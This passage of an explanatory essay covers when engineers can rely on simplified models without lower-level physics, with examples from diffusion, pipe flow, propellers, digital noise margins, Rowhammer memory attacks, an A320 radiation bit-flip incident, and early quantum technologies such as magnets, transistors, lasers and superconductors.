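The same proportional error in the Earth's circumference would be a quarter of a millimetre, so the designer of a compressor can treat pressure as a single number.

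Averaging works less well with fewer particles. A cube of air ten nanometres across contains about 25 molecules, and their number varies by about 20 per cent. Chip designers face a similar problem, because the voltage at which a transistor switches on depends partly on the number of impurity atoms in the silicon. If a small transistor contains about 100 of these atoms, the number varies by about 10 per cent between transistors designed to be identical.

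Averaging can also fail in a large system if the particles stop varying independently. At about 31 °C and 73 times atmospheric pressure, carbon dioxide reaches its *critical point*, where the difference between liquid and gas disappears. Its molecules gather in clumps of every size, some as large as a wavelength of light, so the clear fluid turns milky.

### Insensitivity to detail

Physicists can still predict a great deal about fluids near a critical point, because most of the molecular details make no difference there. Kenneth Wilson developed the method that shows this, *renormalisation*, in the early 1970s. For example, a physicist can treat a sheet of iron as a grid of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down and influencing its neighbours. She replaces each block of magnets with one magnet that points the way most of them do, and works out what influences between the new magnets would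 produce the same large-scale pattern. She then repeats these steps on each new grid.

Most details of the original influences shrink with each round, and only a few persist or grow. Materials made of quite different atoms can therefore end up with the same description. For example, large-scale fluctuations have the same statistics in iron near the temperature where it loses its magnetism and in a fluid near its critical point.

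Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, looked for the same effect by asking how precisely an experimenter could infer each microscopic detail from observations. Their simplest example is a model of diffusion, the way ink spreads through still water. Particles start at one site on a line. At each time step, every particle stays where it is or hops up to three sites in either direction. The parameters θ₋₃ to θ₃ are the probabilities of these seven outcomes.

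After one tick, the share of particles at each site is one of the seven numbers. An experimenter can measure all seven equally well and needs all of them to describe the result.

After many ticks, each particle's position is the sum of many hops, and the particles form a bell-shaped cloud. Its position and width depend on only two combinations of the seven numbers:

v = Σ μ θ_μ

D = Σ μ² θ_μ − v²

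Here μ runs from −3 to 3. The drift v is the average hop, and D is the variance of a hop. After t ticks, the centre of the cloud has moved by vt, and the cloud's standard deviation is √(Dt).

If all seven moves are equally likely, v is 0 and D is (9 + 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 + 9) ÷ 7 = 4. A second rule, under which particles never hop exactly two sites and make each of the other five moves a fifth of the time, gives the same v and D. After one tick, the two rules can be told apart because only the first puts any particles two sites from the start. After 100 ticks, both clouds have a standard deviation of 20 sites, and the share of particles at the starting site differs by only about 0.04 per cent of its value.

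Machta and colleagues calculated how the observations' sensitivity to each feature of the cloud changes over time. The last column below follows from their formula if the cloud has no average drift and the measurement error is the same at every site.

| Feature of the cloud | Sensitivity grows or shrinks as | Data needed for the same accuracy after waiting 100 times longer |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of particles | t^(3/2) | 1,000 times less |
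| Drift | t^(1/2) | 10 times less |
| Spread | t^(−1/2) | 10 times more |
| Lopsidedness | t^(−3/2) | 1,000 times more |
| Shape of the peak | t^(−5/2) | 100,000 times more |

Spread also gets harder to measure, but random motion always produces some, and everything below spread in the table fades faster. The standard equation for diffusion therefore has terms only for particle creation, drift and spread.

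Machta and colleagues found a similar pattern in a grid of magnets with 13 parameters. As they looked at fewer and more widely spaced magnets, only two combinations of parameters stayed important: the distance from the critical temperature and the strength of the external magnetic field. Models of radioactive decay and of signalling inside cells also depend mainly on a few combinations, although nobody has a systematic way to zoom out from them. According to *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015), this line of research began as a practical effort to fit parameters to data.

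*Invariance before structure* (2026) calls this effect parameter-space compression. The seven hopping probabilities, for example, matter only through v and D. The paper distinguishes this from state-space compression, in which a coarse description of a system's present state is enough to predict its future, as when a single pressure replaces the motions of 10²² molecules.

A correct low-level model that tracked every hop would give the same cloud with more work. But as Machta and colleagues point out, nobody could infer the bond angle of a water molecule from watching diffusion, and knowing the angle would hardly help anyone predict the diffusion. We know from the theory that D is the number to measure, but its value for ink in water still depends on the molecules, so someone has to measure it.

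The low-level physics matters again at small enough distances or short enough times. In an air-filled hard disk, the read head flies less than ten nanometres above the surface. A molecule of air travels about 70 nanometres between collisions, so the air in the gap doesn't behave like a continuous fluid, and designers have to correct the usual equations to account for the motion of molecules.

### Measured coefficients

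Engineers often know which quantities matter without being able to calculate their combined effect. A law of nature can't depend on whether people measure in feet or metres, so engineers can rewrite it in terms of ratios that have no units. This method, called *dimensional analysis*, reduces the number of experiments they need.

The pressure lost per metre in a smooth pipe depends on the pipe's diameter d and on the fluid's speed V, density ρ and viscosity η. An engineer who tried ten values of each would need 10,000 tests. But the four quantities combine into a single ratio, the Reynolds number, named after the engineer Osborne Reynolds:

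Re = ρ V d ÷ η

For water at 20 °C moving at 1 metre per second through a 25-millimetre pipe, it is

998 × 1 × 0.025 ÷ 0.001 ≈ 25,000

Flow in a pipe is usually smooth below about 2,300 and turbulent above about 4,000, so this flow is turbulent. The lost pressure is

pressure loss per metre = f × ρ V² ÷ (2d)

where the coefficient f depends only on the Reynolds number. Ten tests could now trace the whole curve. In 1913 Heinrich Blasius fitted the formula f = 0.316 ÷ Re^(1/4) to measurements of turbulent flow in smooth pipes. It gives f ≈ 0.025 in this case and a loss of about 500 pascals per metre. Air at 15 metres per second in the same pipe has the same Reynolds number, so an engineer could measure f with air and use it for water. The formula becomes inaccurate above a Reynolds number of about 100,000, and rust inside the pipe increases the loss.

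Walter Vincenti describes a larger example in his 1990 book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*. From 1916 to 1926, William Durand and Everett Lesley tested model propellers in a wind tunnel at Stanford University because propeller theory was not accurate enough for design. They varied five features of the blades, with three values for pitch (how far the propeller would advance in one turn if it screwed through a solid) and two for each of the others, such as width and cross-section. That made 48 models (3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2), each three feet across.

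To apply the results to a full-sized propeller, a designer uses the ratio

J = V ÷ (n D)

where V is now the speed of flight, n the number of turns per second and D the propeller's diameter. Propellers of the same shape at the same J have the same thrust coefficient C in

thrust = C × ρ n² D⁴

A nine-foot propeller turning 25 times a second at 100 miles per hour has an advance ratio, J, of about 0.65. A three-foot model turning 30 times a second in a 40-mile-per-hour wind has the same J. The large propeller produces about 56 times the model's thrust.

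Vincenti calls this method *parameter variation* and argues that its strength is giving engineers reliable data when they have no useful quantitative theory. The students who adjusted the wheel in Lille also varied parameters, but Durand and Lesley covered the possibilities systematically and published the results in a form that let designers choose propellers nobody had tested.

Durand and Lesley had to make assumptions about the air to scale their results from model to aircraft. The model had a lower Reynolds number than the real propeller, and they assumed that this made little difference. When they later compared their models with full-sized propellers in flight, the agreement was good enough for design. They also left out the compression of the air, which reduces a propeller's efficiency when its blade tips approach the speed of sound. The tips of the model in the example move at less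 than half the speed of the full-sized propeller's tips, so a designer who relied only on the model would miss this loss.

A coefficient is also only as accurate as the instrument used to measure it. The software blogger ezyang, in *Measurement, quantification and reduction*, describes how early thermometers calibrated at the same two points still disagreed at temperatures in between, because different liquids expand differently. Scientists had no accepted theory of heat to decide which was right. In the nineteenth century, Henri Victor Regnault set the theories aside and rejected any type of thermometer whose readings varied with details such as how the glass was blown. Instruments of the same type can agree and still measure temperature incorrectly, but if they disagree, they are no use for design.

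Engineers allow for the remaining uncertainty with a *safety factor*. An aircraft's structure normally has to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load its designers expect in service. The margin covers weak batches of metal and unusually rough air, but it doesn't protect against a mechanism the calculation left out. For example, repeated loads well below the limit can slowly make a crack grow, so designers have to deal with metal fatigue separately.

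### Designed separation

Averaging and insensitivity to detail come from nature, but engineers can also build a machine so that one level seldom disturbs another. Digital electronics is the clearest case. In one common family of chips, a part that sends a 0 must put out less than 0.4 volts, and a part that receives a signal must read anything up to 0.8 volts as a 0. The difference is the *noise margin*:

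0.8 V − 0.4 V = 0.4 V

Suppose a part sends 0.35 volts and interference adds 0.3. The next part receives 0.65 volts, reads it as a 0, and sends a fresh signal below 0.4 volts, so the error disappears at every step. In a chain of 1,000 analogue amplifiers, each adding a random error of 1 per cent, the errors would build up to about 32 per cent.

Programmers can therefore work with 0s and 1s and ignore voltages, as long as the noise stays small. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05 volts. It would have to reach eight standard deviations to turn a 0.4-volt signal into an error, so a part that reads its input a billion times a second would misread it about once every 19 days. With twice the noise, it would make about 30,000 errors a second. The circuit that Thompson's program evolved had no such rules about voltage or timing, which helps explain why a change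 in temperature disrupted it.

Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, gave a more general argument in his 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity*. He imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. Both have to stop whenever a customer calls, and an unfinished assembly then falls to pieces. One builds each watch in a single assembly, while the other makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. With a 1 in 100 chance of interruption each time a part is added, the first finishes only one attempt in about 23,000, while the second finishes about nine in ten of the units he starts. Simon concluded that complex things, both natural and man-made, are much more likely to come into existence if they are built from stable units.

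He called systems *nearly decomposable* when their parts interact strongly within a module but only weakly between modules. Each module behaves almost independently over short periods, and over long periods it depends only on the overall effect of the others. A thermostat, for instance, responds to the average warmth of the next room but not to each draught in it. A modular description should fail when the effects between modules become strong enough to matter, which may happen if designers move modules closer together or make each one easier to disturb.

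### Memory that its neighbours can change

This has happened in DRAM, the main memory of most computers. Each bit is stored as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the computer has to refresh every row of capacitors, typically every 64 milliseconds. To read a row, the computer opens it by raising the voltage on a wire that runs along it. Manufacturers have packed the rows so tightly that opening and closing one tens of thousands of times between refreshes can flip bits in the next row, even though programmers assume that reading one row leaves the others unchanged. A chip from the previous generation of DRAM, DDR4, can open a row more than a million times in 64 milliseconds. Researchers first described this problem, called *Rowhammer*, in 2014.

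*Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) explains how the charge moves. When a neighbouring row's wire switches on, defects in the silicon near it trap electrons. When the wire switches off, the defects release them, and some drift into the next cell and can change a 1 to a 0. If the wire runs past a cell without sharing the cell's patch of silicon, it pulls electrons out of the cell instead. Not all of them return, so a 0 can become a 1.

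Earlier physical models predicted that hammering the rows on both sides would change bits almost only from 1 to 0, but tests on real chips showed changes in both directions. The simulations matched the tests once they included the two wires' different distances from the cell and the uneven distribution of defects.

Chip makers had to protect memory before anyone had this explanation, so they based their defences on measurements, mainly the smallest number of openings that flips a bit. Testers can more easily count how many bits flip after a very large number of openings, but *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* warns against using one figure to estimate the other. In double-sided tests, changes from 0 to 1 appear first, but changes from 1 to 0 are more common later.

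A standard defence counts how often the computer opens certain rows and refreshes their neighbours when the count gets too high. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* explains that these counters track only a few rows, so attackers get round them by hammering many rows at once. Newer DDR5 memory has better defences and at first seemed much safer. The first successful attack on it worked on only 1 of 10 modules. But according to *TFL* (2026), a paper on attacks against language models, its cells were no sturdier than before.

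Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *Phoenix*, worked out how the DDR5 defences operate and found gaps spread over thousands of refreshes. Their attack stays in step with the refreshes and corrects itself when it misses one. It flipped bits in all 15 devices they tested and gave them full control of an ordinary computer in as little as 109 seconds.

Attackers can flip bits in memory without running a program directly on the computer's processor. In *Thunderhammer* (2025), Dumitru, Kennell and colleagues flipped bits in DDR4 memory from a device plugged into a Thunderbolt port. In April 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier reported in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that researchers had flipped bits in the memory of graphics processors and used the flipped bits to take over the whole machine.

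Noise margins protect against accidental disturbances, which rarely combine in the worst way, but an attacker can choose the worst pattern and repeat it. Google and Marazzi et al. favour a defence that counts how often each memory row is opened, which wouldn't depend on guessing which rows an attacker will use. An approved standard for this now exists, but current DDR5 systems don't support it.

### Flight controls and radiation

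On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in clear, smooth air when its nose suddenly dropped. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the dive within about five seconds. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes American accident investigations.

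Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. A high-energy particle that passes through a chip can leave enough charge to flip a bit. The problem affected only one type of elevator and aileron computer, which moves the control surfaces on the tail and wings, when it ran software version L104. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) instructed airlines to return to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) warns that, in the worst case, the fault could move the elevator far enough to overload the aircraft's structure.

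The action affected about 6,000 aircraft, roughly half of the A320 family. The repair took about three hours of work per aircraft, and airlines had modified all but about 100 of them by 1 December. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 aircraft registered in the United States but estimated that only about 550 might need the change.

It is still not certain that radiation caused the dive. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, an account by the Belgian space-weather centre, reports that Airbus tested many scenarios on a simulator with real aircraft components and ruled out all but radiation. It adds that no solar particle storm was under way that day, so a cosmic ray from outside the solar system is a more likely cause than the Sun. The American investigators, whose investigation was still open in May 2026, say Airbus's preliminary assessment identified only a concern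 with the software's design as a possible contributing factor. But the case for replacing L104 didn't depend on which particle caused the dive, or even on whether a particle caused it.

A software change could make a computer vulnerable to radiation. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that airliners don't normally use radiation-hardened chips, which are bigger, heavier and slower. Aircraft designers expect bits to flip and make the system catch the errors. Several computers may do the same calculation and outvote one that disagrees. Error-correcting memory repairs many single flips, but not those inside the processor.

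Daniels, a software safety engineer, helped write the landing-gear software for the Airbus A380. His team kept three copies of every critical value, one of them with all its bits reversed, so the program could detect a damaged copy and restore it from another. He suspects that L104 added a function that lacked such protection and that the other computers did not check, but he says this is a guess.

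Bit flips may be fairly common at cruising altitude. According to SIDC, aircraft memory could have had about 60 errors per hour per gigabyte at the peak of a solar storm on 11 November 2025. At that rate, a computer with one megabyte of memory would have an error about every 17 hours. Because the dive came so soon after the update, Daniels thinks that particles must flip bits often and that most aircraft systems cope with it.

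### What keeps the lower level out of sight?

Rowhammer and the A320 problem both broke the abstraction that memory keeps what a program writes to it. In DRAM, the abstraction relied on rows barely affecting one another, which stopped being true as manufacturers packed them closer together. In the A320, if Airbus and Daniels are right, it relied on another part of the system catching a flipped bit, and a software update removed or bypassed that protection.

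To judge whether a level of description is reliable, a builder can ask which assumption lets them ignore the level below, and which changes would break that assumption. Those changes call for a new check. A propeller chart needs to be rechecked when the blade tips move faster, even if the blades keep the same shape. A digital circuit needs to be rechecked when its designers lower the voltage, because the noise margin usually shrinks too. Such changes take a machine outside its tested range, however many years it has worked well.

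People can only check assumptions that they know about. Programmers have a saying, the "law of leaky abstractions", that every attempt to hide a system's low-level details fails, or "leaks", somewhere. ezyang discusses this law and asks whether anyone needs a deeper explanation except when there is a leak. Waiting for a leak is reasonable if the program crashes harmlessly, but for an aircraft or a computer under attack, engineers have to look for leaks in advance, for instance by deliberately flipping bits during tests.

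When the low-level physics does matter, builders rarely need all of it. The A380 team had to know that a particle can flip a bit and is unlikely to damage two separate copies at once, but they didn't need to model the particle's path through the silicon or the star it came from.

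## What did quantum technology need from quantum theory?

Quantum theory is the physics behind transistors, lasers and medical scanners. Physicists disagree about what kind of world it describes, but engineers can use it for an entire career without taking a position.

"Quantum theory" can mean three things. The *formalism* is the mathematics, namely the Schrödinger equation and a rule for turning wave functions into probabilities of measured results. A *simplified model* keeps only the parts of the formalism that matter for some purpose, and density functional theory is a source of such models. An *interpretation* is an account of what the mathematics describes, for example that the wave function is a physical thing, or that it is a summary of what somebody knows. A builder might need one of these and not the others, and some builders made working devices before any of them existed.

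### Magnets

The first documented compass appears in an eleventh-century Chinese manuscript, according to *Quantitative theory of magnetic interactions in solids* (2022). In 1600 the English physician William Gilbert described how a smith could magnetise an iron bar by pointing it north and hammering it as it cooled. He could not have known why iron stays magnetic, because classical physics cannot correctly explain it.

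The *Bohr–van Leeuwen theorem* states that a collection of charged particles obeying classical physics has no magnetisation in thermal equilibrium, even inside a magnetic field. Niels Bohr showed this in his doctoral thesis of 1911, and Hendrika Johanna van Leeuwen reached the same result independently in 1919. A magnetic field pushes a moving charge sideways, which changes its direction but not its energy. In equilibrium, the probability of any state of motion depends only on its energy, so the field does not change how likely each motion is. As many electrons circulate one way as the other, and their magnetic effects cancel.

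Singh (2018), in *The story of magnetism*, gives the formal version. For one electron of mass m and charge e, physicists add up all possible positions r and momenta p, giving less weight to states of higher energy:

Z = ∫∫ exp(−[(p − eA/c)² ÷ 2m + V(r)] ÷ kT) dp dr

Here A represents the magnetic field, V the electrical forces, c the speed of light, k Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. The sum covers every momentum p from minus infinity to plus infinity, so renaming p − eA/c as p′ removes A from the formula without changing the total. The magnetisation is proportional to the rate at which the logarithm of Z changes with the field, so it is zero.

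People often shorten the theorem to "there is no classical magnetism". *Meissner effect, diamagnetism, and classical physics* (2011) adds that its more interesting consequence concerns *diamagnetism*, the weak repulsion that a magnet causes in materials such as copper and water. Iron's magnetism already depends on a quantum property, the spin of its electrons. In 1905, Paul Langevin produced a successful theory of some magnetic materials by assuming that each atom is a tiny magnet of fixed strength. Nothing in classical physics keeps that strength fixed, although the theory looked classical. The physicist John Van Vleck later remarked that Langevin "was quantizing the system without realizing it".

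Werner Heisenberg explained in 1928 why the atomic magnets in iron line up. Quantum theory links the spins of neighbouring electrons to how they share space, and so to their electrical energy. In iron, that energy is lower when the spins are parallel. According to Singh, Yakov Dorfman had fired electrons through magnetised and unmagnetised nickel foil in 1927 and concluded from their deflection that the aligning force was not magnetic.

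By then metallurgists had been improving magnets for decades. In 1917 Kotaro Honda in Japan found a cobalt steel that resisted demagnetisation about three times as well as earlier magnet steels. Sailors, smiths and metallurgists had all relied on a quantum effect, but none had needed quantum theory. So the fact that a device depends on some piece of physics doesn't show that its makers had to know it.

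### Crystals that detected radio and gave off light

In 1874 the German physicist Ferdinand Braun touched a crystal of galena, a lead ore, with a thin wire and found that current flowed freely in only one direction. The Computer History Museum's *1874* notes that the effect had no useful application until radio arrived. A radio signal makes current swing back and forth too fast for an earphone to follow. A contact like Braun's passes only half of each swing. The resulting current rises and falls with the strength of the signal, and the earphone can turn that variation into sound.

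Engineers found good crystals by testing them. The Computer History Museum's *1901* describes how the American engineer Greenleaf Pickard tried thousands of mineral samples between 1902 and 1906 and got some of his best results from silicon. Listeners at home also used trial and error, moving the wire across the crystal until they heard a station. Most scientists thought the contact worked by heating. George Washington Pierce at Harvard tested this between 1907 and 1909 by recording the current on an early oscilloscope. He found none of the delay that heating would cause, which ruled out that explanation, but he had no better one.

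Explaining the crystal detector, an early radio component in which a metal wire touched a crystal, required quantum theory. In 1931 Alan Wilson worked out that electrons in a crystal can have only certain ranges of energy, called *bands*, with gaps between them. A completely full band carries no current, because its electrons have no free states to move into. In a *semiconductor* such as silicon, the gap above the full band is small, and a few foreign atoms can supply either spare electrons or *holes*, vacancies that behave like positive charges. Material with spare electrons is *n-type* and material with holes is *p-type*. Łukasiak and Jakubowski's *History of Semiconductors* credits Walter Schottky and Nevill Mott with the first models, in 1938, of the barrier that forms where a metal touches a semiconductor. By then most radio makers had switched from crystal detectors to vacuum tubes,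 which behaved more predictably, though engineers later brought the crystal detector back for wartime radar.

Light-emitting diodes had a similar start. In 1907 Henry Round of the Marconi company put a voltage across a crystal of carborundum (silicon carbide) and saw it glow yellow. Electronics Notes' *LED History* reprints his note, in which he asked for references to any investigation of the effect. Oleg Losev, a Russian technician, studied it in the 1920s. He found that a drop of benzine on the crystal evaporated no faster when the crystal was glowing, so the light did not come from heat. He guessed correctly that quantum physics would explain it.

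An electron gives off light when it drops across the gap into a hole, and the size of the gap sets the colour:

wavelength in nanometres ≈ 1,240 ÷ gap in electronvolts

Gallium arsenide, with a gap of 1.4 electronvolts, gives infrared light at about 890 nanometres. Gallium nitride, with a gap of 3.4 electronvolts, gives ultraviolet at 365 nanometres. Blue light needs a gap of about 2.8 electronvolts, which a manufacturer can reach by mixing in some indium. The theory also explains why Round's carborundum glowed so dimly. An electron there can drop across the gap only if a vibration of the crystal takes up some momentum at the same moment, which seldom happens.

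Researchers at Philips therefore knew by the end of the 1950s that gallium nitride was a promising material. Making usable crystals took another thirty years, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Efficient blue light-emitting diodes leading to bright and energy-saving white light sources* (2014). The early crystals were rough and impure, and nobody could make them p-type. After a long series of experiments, Isamu Akasaki, Hiroshi Amano and their colleagues grew good crystals in 1986 by first laying down 30 nanometres of aluminium nitride at a lower temperature. A few years later, while examining a sample with an electron microscope, they noticed that it glowed more brightly under the beam, which was making the material p-type.

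In 1992 Shuji Nakamura's group showed that heating the crystal also made it p-type, and later that year they explained why. Hydrogen left over from manufacture had attached to the magnesium atoms that were supposed to supply the holes, and either treatment removed it. Band theory helped these researchers choose their material, but they learned how to make it by persistence and chance, and the explanation of the p-type treatment came last.

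### The transistor

The transistor is more plausibly a product of theory. John Bardeen, one of its inventors, said in his Nobel lecture, *Semiconductor research leading to the point contact transistor* (1956), that the invention depended on theoretical foundations from the 1930s and on the purer germanium and silicon of the 1940s. But he and Walter Brattain built it at Bell Laboratories after their group had set out to make a different device.

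In 1945 William Shockley proposed an amplifier in which a voltage on a metal plate would draw charge into a thin layer of semiconductor beneath it and so change how well the layer conducted. Julius Lilienfeld had patented devices based on this *field effect* in the early 1930s. According to theory, Shockley's version should have worked, but he saw no effect. His colleague John Bardeen suggested that electrons caught in *surface states*, energy levels that exist only at the edge of the crystal, were shielding the interior. The charge gathered in these states and could not carry current.

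The explanation gave the group a specific problem to work on. On 17 November 1947 Brattain, following a suggestion from the chemist Robert Gibney, found that he could overcome the shielding by immersing the semiconductor in a conducting liquid. Riordan and Hoddeson (1997) write that this set off the work that led to the first transistor a month later. Bardeen and Brattain then tried to replace the liquid with a thin oxide layer with a spot of gold on top. Brattain accidentally washed the oxide off, so the gold touched the germanium directly, and the current changed in a way the field effect could not explain.

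They followed this up and in December pressed two gold contacts on to the germanium, about a twentieth of a millimetre apart. A small current into one contact controlled a more powerful signal at the other. The first contact injected holes, which travelled to the second and increased its current.

At first the inventors disagreed about how their device worked. Bardeen and Brattain thought the holes moved along the surface, while Shockley thought they moved through the body of the crystal. In February 1948 John Shive put the contacts on opposite faces of a slice a tenth of a millimetre thick, which made the route along the surface much longer than the route through the crystal. The transistor still worked, so the holes had to be passing through the crystal. Shockley then presented a theory of a different transistor, a sandwich of n-type and p-type layers with no delicate point contacts. According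 to Łukasiak and Jakubowski, the first transistors were extremely unstable, and the layered kind was much better, though harder to make.

Physicists at Purdue University had come close to the same discovery. A group there was studying germanium for radar, and Ralph Bray, a graduate student, had noticed that its resistance fell unexpectedly under short voltage pulses. Injected holes caused the drop. Bray (1997) later investigated why Bell Laboratories had made the discovery and Purdue had not, and described it as an accident of the kind that favours people who are prepared. The Bell group knew the theory of holes, but they were also looking for an amplifier, so they recognised one when it appeared.

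The theory that designers went on to use is much simpler than the Schrödinger equation. For a junction between p-type and n-type material, Shockley derived

I = I₀ × (exp(qV ÷ kT) − 1)

where I is the current, V the voltage and q the charge of an electron. At room temperature, every extra 0.06 volts in the forward direction multiplies the current by ten. In the reverse direction the exponential vanishes and the current never exceeds I₀, which may be a billionth of an amp or less. Planck's constant, which appears throughout quantum mechanics, is absent from this equation. It enters only through I₀, and a designer can measure I₀ or read it from a data sheet. Physicists needed the formalism to find the model, but circuit designers need only the model.

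The field effect did eventually work. Around 1960, Mohamed Atalla's group at Bell was trying to make transistors more reliable and found that a layer of silicon dioxide stabilised the silicon surface. Atalla's colleagues used this layer to build a field-effect transistor, and more than 90 per cent of integrated circuits now use its descendants.

### The laser

Albert Einstein supplied the main idea behind the laser in 1916 and 1917, before the modern formalism existed. An atom in its lower energy state can absorb light of the right frequency and jump to a higher one. Einstein argued that light of the same frequency can also make an atom in the higher state drop down and add its energy to the beam. He called the second process *stimulated emission*. The two are equally likely for any one atom (if each level is a single state), so whether a material dims or amplifies the beam depends on numbers:

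change in the light ∝ N₂ − N₁

N₂ is the number of atoms in the higher state and N₁ the number in the lower. In thermal equilibrium the higher state always has fewer:

N₂ ÷ N₁ = exp(−hf ÷ kT)

where h is Planck's constant and f the frequency. For red light at room temperature the ratio is about 10⁻³⁰, so practically every atom is ready to absorb. To build an amplifier, someone has to bring about a *population inversion*, in which N₂ exceeds N₁.

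This is easier with microwaves. For ammonia molecules at 24 billion cycles per second, the ratio is about 0.996, so the two states hold almost equal numbers of molecules. Charles Townes, who had learned microwave engineering by working on wartime radar, used electric fields to remove the lower-energy molecules from a beam of ammonia and sent the rest into a metal cavity. In 1954 his group at Columbia University had a working *maser*, the microwave forerunner of the laser.

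Several eminent physicists had told Townes that the maser would fail. Isidor Rabi and Polykarp Kusch, the former and current heads of his department, asked him to stop wasting money months before it worked. By Townes's account, Bohr and the mathematician John von Neumann also said it was impossible when he told them how pure its frequency was. American Spectator's *Carver Mead* (2001) repeats the story but replaces the maser with a laser and dates it to 1956, four years before anyone had built a laser.

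The critics' objection to the maser came from the uncertainty principle. Each molecule spent about a ten-thousandth of a second in the cavity, and a process that short cannot have a frequency more definite than about 10,000 cycles per second. That limit holds for a single molecule, but in a maser each molecule adds to an existing wave, which lasts much longer than any molecule stays in the cavity. Von Neumann saw this within about a quarter of an hour. The critics had drawn the wrong conclusion from a correct formalism, and a working device was a quick way to discover the error.

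Theodore Maiman built the first laser in 1960 from a rod of ruby. In Scientific American's *What Is Quantum Mechanics Good for?*, the physicist James Kakalios compares the electrons in such a laser to a theatre audience. A flash of light sends them from the stalls to the balcony, and they fall to a mezzanine just below and stay there. When one drops back to the stalls, the rest follow together, releasing their energy as light of a single colour. Other researchers had given up on ruby because a published measurement showed that it gave back only about 1 per cent of the light it absorbed. Maiman measured it again and got about 75 per cent. He needed Einstein's theory of stimulated emission to know what to aim for, but he also had to correct the measurement to know that ruby would work.

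### Superconductors without an agreed theory

A *superconductor* carries current with no resistance. In 1957 John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained how this happens in ordinary metals. Vibrations of the crystal bind electrons into pairs, which move together without scattering. Many physicists took the theory to imply that no material would superconduct at temperatures much more than 30 degrees above absolute zero. The best-known empirical rules for finding new superconductors included avoiding oxides.

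In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM in Zurich, found signs of superconductivity at about 35 kelvin in an oxide of copper, lanthanum and barium. Within a year another group had made a related compound that superconducted at 93 kelvin, warm enough to cool with liquid nitrogen. Müller had chosen oxides because electrons in some of them strongly distort the crystal around them, which he expected to favor superconductivity. Most specialists now doubt that this distortion explains the electron pairing behind the superconductivity, so Müller seems to have found the right materials by following a questionable theory.

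Physicists have established that electrons in the copper-oxide superconductors travel in pairs, as in ordinary superconductors, but that the pairs have a different shape. They still disagreed about what binds the pairs in September 2021, when the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems tested a large magnet wound from copper-oxide tape. The magnet reached 20 tesla, roughly 400,000 times the Earth's magnetic field. Fusion engineers want strong fields because the power from a given volume of plasma rises roughly as the fourth power of the field, so doubling the field gives about sixteen times the power.

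To design such a magnet, engineers measure how much current the tape can carry at each temperature, field strength and angle. They also use a theory that Vitaly Ginzburg and Lev Landau published in 1950, which describes how superconductors behave in magnetic fields regardless of what binds the electrons together. Manufacturers learned by experiment that neighbouring grains of the oxide must line up closely, because a misalignment of 10 or 15 degrees can cut the current about tenfold.

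The lack of a theory of pairing did not hold this magnet back, but the team also lacked knowledge of how heat and current spread through a failing coil, which has little to do with electron pairs. In the last test they deliberately let the magnet overheat, and part of one of its 16 plates melted. Their computer models had given consistent predictions for normal operation but conflicting ones for overheating. In January 2026 the company announced that it had installed the first of 18 magnets in SPARC, its test reactor in Massachusetts. A theory of pairing would matter more to someone looking for a better superconductor, who now has to search largely by trial.

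### What the equations mean

None of these builders needed an interpretation of quantum mechanics, and physicists have never agreed on one. The main difficulty is the *measurement problem*. Suppose an electron's spin is in a *superposition*, a combination of up and down with weights a and b. If an instrument registers each case correctly and also obeys the Schrödinger equation, the result is

a × (spin up, pointer up) + b × (spin down, pointer down)

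The equation keeps both terms, but an experimenter sees the pointer in one position. Textbooks therefore add the rule that the chance of seeing "up" is |a|², and that after seeing "up" one keeps only the "up" term. The rule works extremely well, but it does not specify what counts as a measurement or what happens to the other term.

An engineer can use |a|² without settling this. The physicist David Mermin expressed that attitude in 1989 when he summed up what the *Copenhagen interpretation* meant to him as "shut up and calculate". That interpretation, which descends from Bohr and Heisenberg, holds roughly that a particle's properties have no definite values until someone measures them. *Shut up and let me think!* (Echenique-Robba, 2013) points out that people often credit Mermin's phrase to Richard Feynman.

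For quantum theory's centenary in 2025, *Nature* emailed more than 15,000 researchers and received over 1,100 replies, mostly from physicists. Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reprints the results.

| Favoured interpretation | Rough claim | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | Properties become definite when measured | 36% |
| Epistemic | The wave function describes knowledge | 17% |
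| Many worlds | Every outcome happens, in separate branches | 15% |
| Bohmian mechanics | Particles have definite paths, guided by a wave | 7% |
| Spontaneous collapse | Superpositions end by themselves | 4% |
| Relational | States describe relations between systems | 4% |

According to a correction to Nature's *Physicists disagree wildly on what quantum mechanics says about reality* (2025), the many-worlds figure also includes a separate view called consistent histories. Only 24 per cent of respondents thought their favoured interpretation was correct, and the rest considered it adequate or useful. Thirty-six per cent took the wave function to be real, 47 per cent considered it a useful tool and 8 per cent a description of beliefs. Nearly half the experimenters chose the Copenhagen interpretation, but only 20 per cent of those who had worked on the foundations did. Fewer than one in thirteen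 of the people contacted replied, so the exact shares may not represent physicists in general.

Physicists clearly disagree about how to interpret quantum theory, but this has not stopped people from building technology with it. Carver Mead, who invented an important high-frequency transistor and taught a generation to design chips, believes that Bohr's followers derailed conceptual physics for seventy years. His transistors obey the same equations as those of engineers who accept the Copenhagen interpretation. Renato Renner, who works on the foundations of quantum theory, told *Nature* that nobody would have a quantum computer if everyone were like him.

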